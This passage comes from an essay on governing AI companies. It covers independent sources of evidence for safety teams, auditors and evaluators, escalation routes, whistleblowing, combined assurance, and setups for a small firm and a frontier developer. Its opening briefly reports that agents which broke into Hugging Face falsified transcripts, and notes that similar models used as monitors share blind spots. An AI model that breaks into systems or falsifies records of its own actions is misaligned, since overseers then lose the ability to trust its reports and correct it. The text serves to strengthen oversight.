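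In an AI company, each body can have a source of information that the others don't control. The safety team runs its own tests, internal auditors start from the access logs, and outside evaluators design their own experiments. Directors can meet engineers without managers in the room, and an ethics board can talk to customers and to the people a product affects. These sources still overlap, however. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had falsified parts of some transcripts, and two auditors who read the same false transcript could both believe it.

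AI tools can also give separate bodies the same blind spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines AI models that write, defend and test the same software. If the models have similar training, one can introduce a flaw that another misses and a third never tests for. The paper cites evidence that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others favours those that resemble it. A company whose safety team, internal auditors and outside evaluators all use the same model to read logs may therefore have fewer independent checks than it thinks. METR used OpenAI's models while investigating OpenAI's agents. There is no sign that this distorted its findings, but rereading a sample with another company's model would take little extra work.

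### Getting a warning to someone who can act

A written escalation route should specify who raises a concern, who must hear it, by when, and what happens if nobody answers. In the hospital example, if the head of product overrules the safety team, the rule could be that the chair of the risk committee hears about it within a day and the release waits for the chair's reply. If the release could go ahead without that reply, the head of product could get around the committee by waiting until Friday.

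NVIDIA has the highest score for escalation in the study of frameworks, partly because it promises regular safety drills. A risk committee could run its own drill by asking a tester to plant a worrying result and timing how long it takes to reach the chair. If the result arrives three weeks later, described as a minor caveat, the directors' other reports may also be late or understated.

Staff also need a way around a manager who blocks the normal route. Internal auditors or an ethics board could be the contact point. For an ethics board to fill this role, Schuett and colleagues point out, employees would have to know about and trust the board, and at least one member would need relevant experience. The route must also bypass the person the complaint is about. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised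 a way to take complaints about that officer to the directors.

Anonymity gives employees only limited protection. If only three of them saw a test result, their manager can guess who reported it, so a company also needs to promise not to retaliate. OpenAI scored 25% on speaking up because its framework included a policy on raising concerns but no such promise. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. A company that hosts evaluators should add a written list of what staff may tell them. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed shows why both sides need one.

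Directors should receive audit reports before anyone has softened them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. They would also let the company correct factual errors, which is fair. If directors get the first draft when executives do, they can see whether a correction fixed an error or removed a criticism.

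Finally, anyone who rejects advice should have to record the decision, the reasons and their own name. Directors could review these rejections every quarter, and urgent ones the same day. The body that gave the advice should decide whether the reply settles the matter. Meta must answer its Oversight Board within 60 days, but it has marked recommendations "complete" without doing what the Oversight Board asked.

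### How checks weaken one another

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the plants less secure. A new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

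Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modeled these ideas in a computer simulation. Adding guards could reduce security when failures had a common cause, and shirking made that worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

AI companies face versions of the same problems. Every extra auditor who can see model weights or unfixed weaknesses adds to the risk of a leak. Shirking can also happen without laziness when, as Schuett describes, two teams each assume that the other is covering a risk. For example, a safety team might believe that the security team is watching the hacking tests, while the security team believes that the safety team is. The simplest remedy is to name one owner for each risk, but only Microsoft scored above 50% for this in the study of frameworks.

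False reassurance is harder to spot because every report may be accurate. A developer could have a certified management system, a clean compliance review and good results from an outside test of its model, although nobody has checked whether its monitors are switched on. Directors who see three favourable reports will feel safer than if they had seen one. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company by one part of it. Every report should therefore state prominently what its writers did not check. An ethics board that gives risk assessments only a quick look should say so too.

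Different checks also take up the same people's time. A large developer could soon receive requests from its internal auditors, the accord's external auditor, the auditor that Illinois requires, evaluators under the EU code, a certifier and METR. The engineer who runs the monitoring system would have to explain it six times, which would leave less time to keep the monitors working. The engineer might also start sending last year's document instead of an up-to-date explanation.

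### Coordinating the checks without merging them

Large companies try to reduce this repetition through combined assurance, which means coordinating everyone who gives assurance to the directors so that they present one coherent picture. Professional standards make the head of internal audit responsible for this coordination. Schuett recommends that the checkers use the same terms, threat models and thresholds, share information about their methods, and submit joint reports where appropriate. Many companies have found combined assurance difficult, often because they never properly settled who was responsible for what.

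A good start is a one-page table that lists the company's main risks down the side and its checking bodies across the top. Each cell records what evidence that body used to check that risk, and when. An empty row means that no body has checked that risk. If every cell in a row cites the same report, all the bodies will miss whatever the report missed, however many have signed off.

Combined assurance can also create blind spots, because it encourages auditors to rely on one another's work. In the invented example, dropping one of the three bodies that share a report would raise the percentage of problems missed only from 20.2% to 21.3%, so the company could safely do without it. But if the one body with its own source started relying on the shared report, the percentage would rise from 6.4% back to 20.2%. A company should therefore share calendars, definitions and most raw records, but let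 each body reach its own conclusions. For the worst risks, someone should also collect some of the evidence afresh. Schuett similarly argues that companies should accept unnecessary duplication rather than risk a gap where a catastrophe is possible.

Joint reports also need some care because they can hide disagreements. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. If they had written a joint report, they might have settled on a sentence about "remaining uncertainty", and the directors would not have learned about the disagreement, which was the most useful information for them.

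### A small firm that buys its AI

A small firm needs very little of this. Take a recruitment agency with 40 employees that buys software to rank job applicants. It doesn't train models, so it has no use for a safety team, and an ethics board would cost more than it was worth. It does need four things:

- **An owner.** One manager keeps a list of the AI tools in use, approves new ones and can switch any of them off.
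- **A second person.** Once a year, someone who doesn't report to that manager compares the list with the firm's invoices and with what staff say they use. The firm could buy a few days of an outside auditor's time for this.
- **A source other than the supplier.** Each month, a recruiter reads 50 applications that the software ranked low, without seeing the ranks of any applicants, mixed with 50 that it ranked high. The firm then counts how many good candidates the software would have rejected.
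- **A route to a director.** Staff and applicants can complain to someone who didn't choose the software.

The monthly sample matters most, because without it the manager, the second person and the director might all rely on the supplier's brochure. It will reveal gross errors but probably not small differences between groups of applicants. To check for those, the agency should ask the supplier for an independent bias audit, which the law may require in New York City. A certificate for the supplier's management system does not replace this audit. The contract should also require the supplier to report incidents and major changes to the software.

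A firm that uses AI for something more dangerous, such as calculating drug doses, should pay for an outside test before anyone relies on the system.

### A frontier developer

A frontier AI developer needs nearly all of these tools. Each body also needs its own source of information and somewhere to take concerns that others have rejected.

| Body | Its own source | What it can do | Where a rejected concern goes |
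|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Tests and live monitoring | Pause training, tests and internal use; advise on releases | The risk committee, within a day |
| Board risk committee | Private meetings with staff, and its own technical adviser | Stop training, internal use or a release | The full board of directors |
| Internal audit | Logs, approvals and interviews | Inspect any control and check repairs | The risk committee |
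| Embedded evaluators | Their own tests and choice of interviews | Publish conclusions without a company veto | The risk committee, then a regulator |
| Ethics board | Customers, affected groups and outside experts | Review plans before a project gets computing power | The board of directors, which must reply in writing |

The head of the safety team should not report to anyone who runs research or products. The risk committee, not executives, should choose the outside evaluators and set their fees, since auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected could no longer choose or pay them. Of the five tools, the ethics board is the easiest to do without, as long as the directors regularly discuss what the company should refuse to build.

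Combining these tools should cause less delay than executives will claim, because most of the work happens alongside development and only the safety team and the risk committee have to act before a release. It is also realistic, because different companies already have many of the parts. OpenAI has a committee of directors that can halt a release, but the company restricts whom some of its evaluators may talk to. Anthropic gives METR much freer access, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a release. A developer with OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's terms for evaluators would be better governed than either company.

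At such a developer, the week of the hospital test would go differently. On Tuesday the safety team finds the result and the head of product disputes it. By Wednesday the chair of the risk committee knows about the disagreement, and the release is on hold until the committee replies. On Thursday the embedded evaluators try to break into the simulated hospitals by their own method. If they succeed, the committee can withhold the model on Friday on the basis of two separate pieces of evidence. If they fail, the committee still has to decide how much a failed attempt proves and may well need another week.
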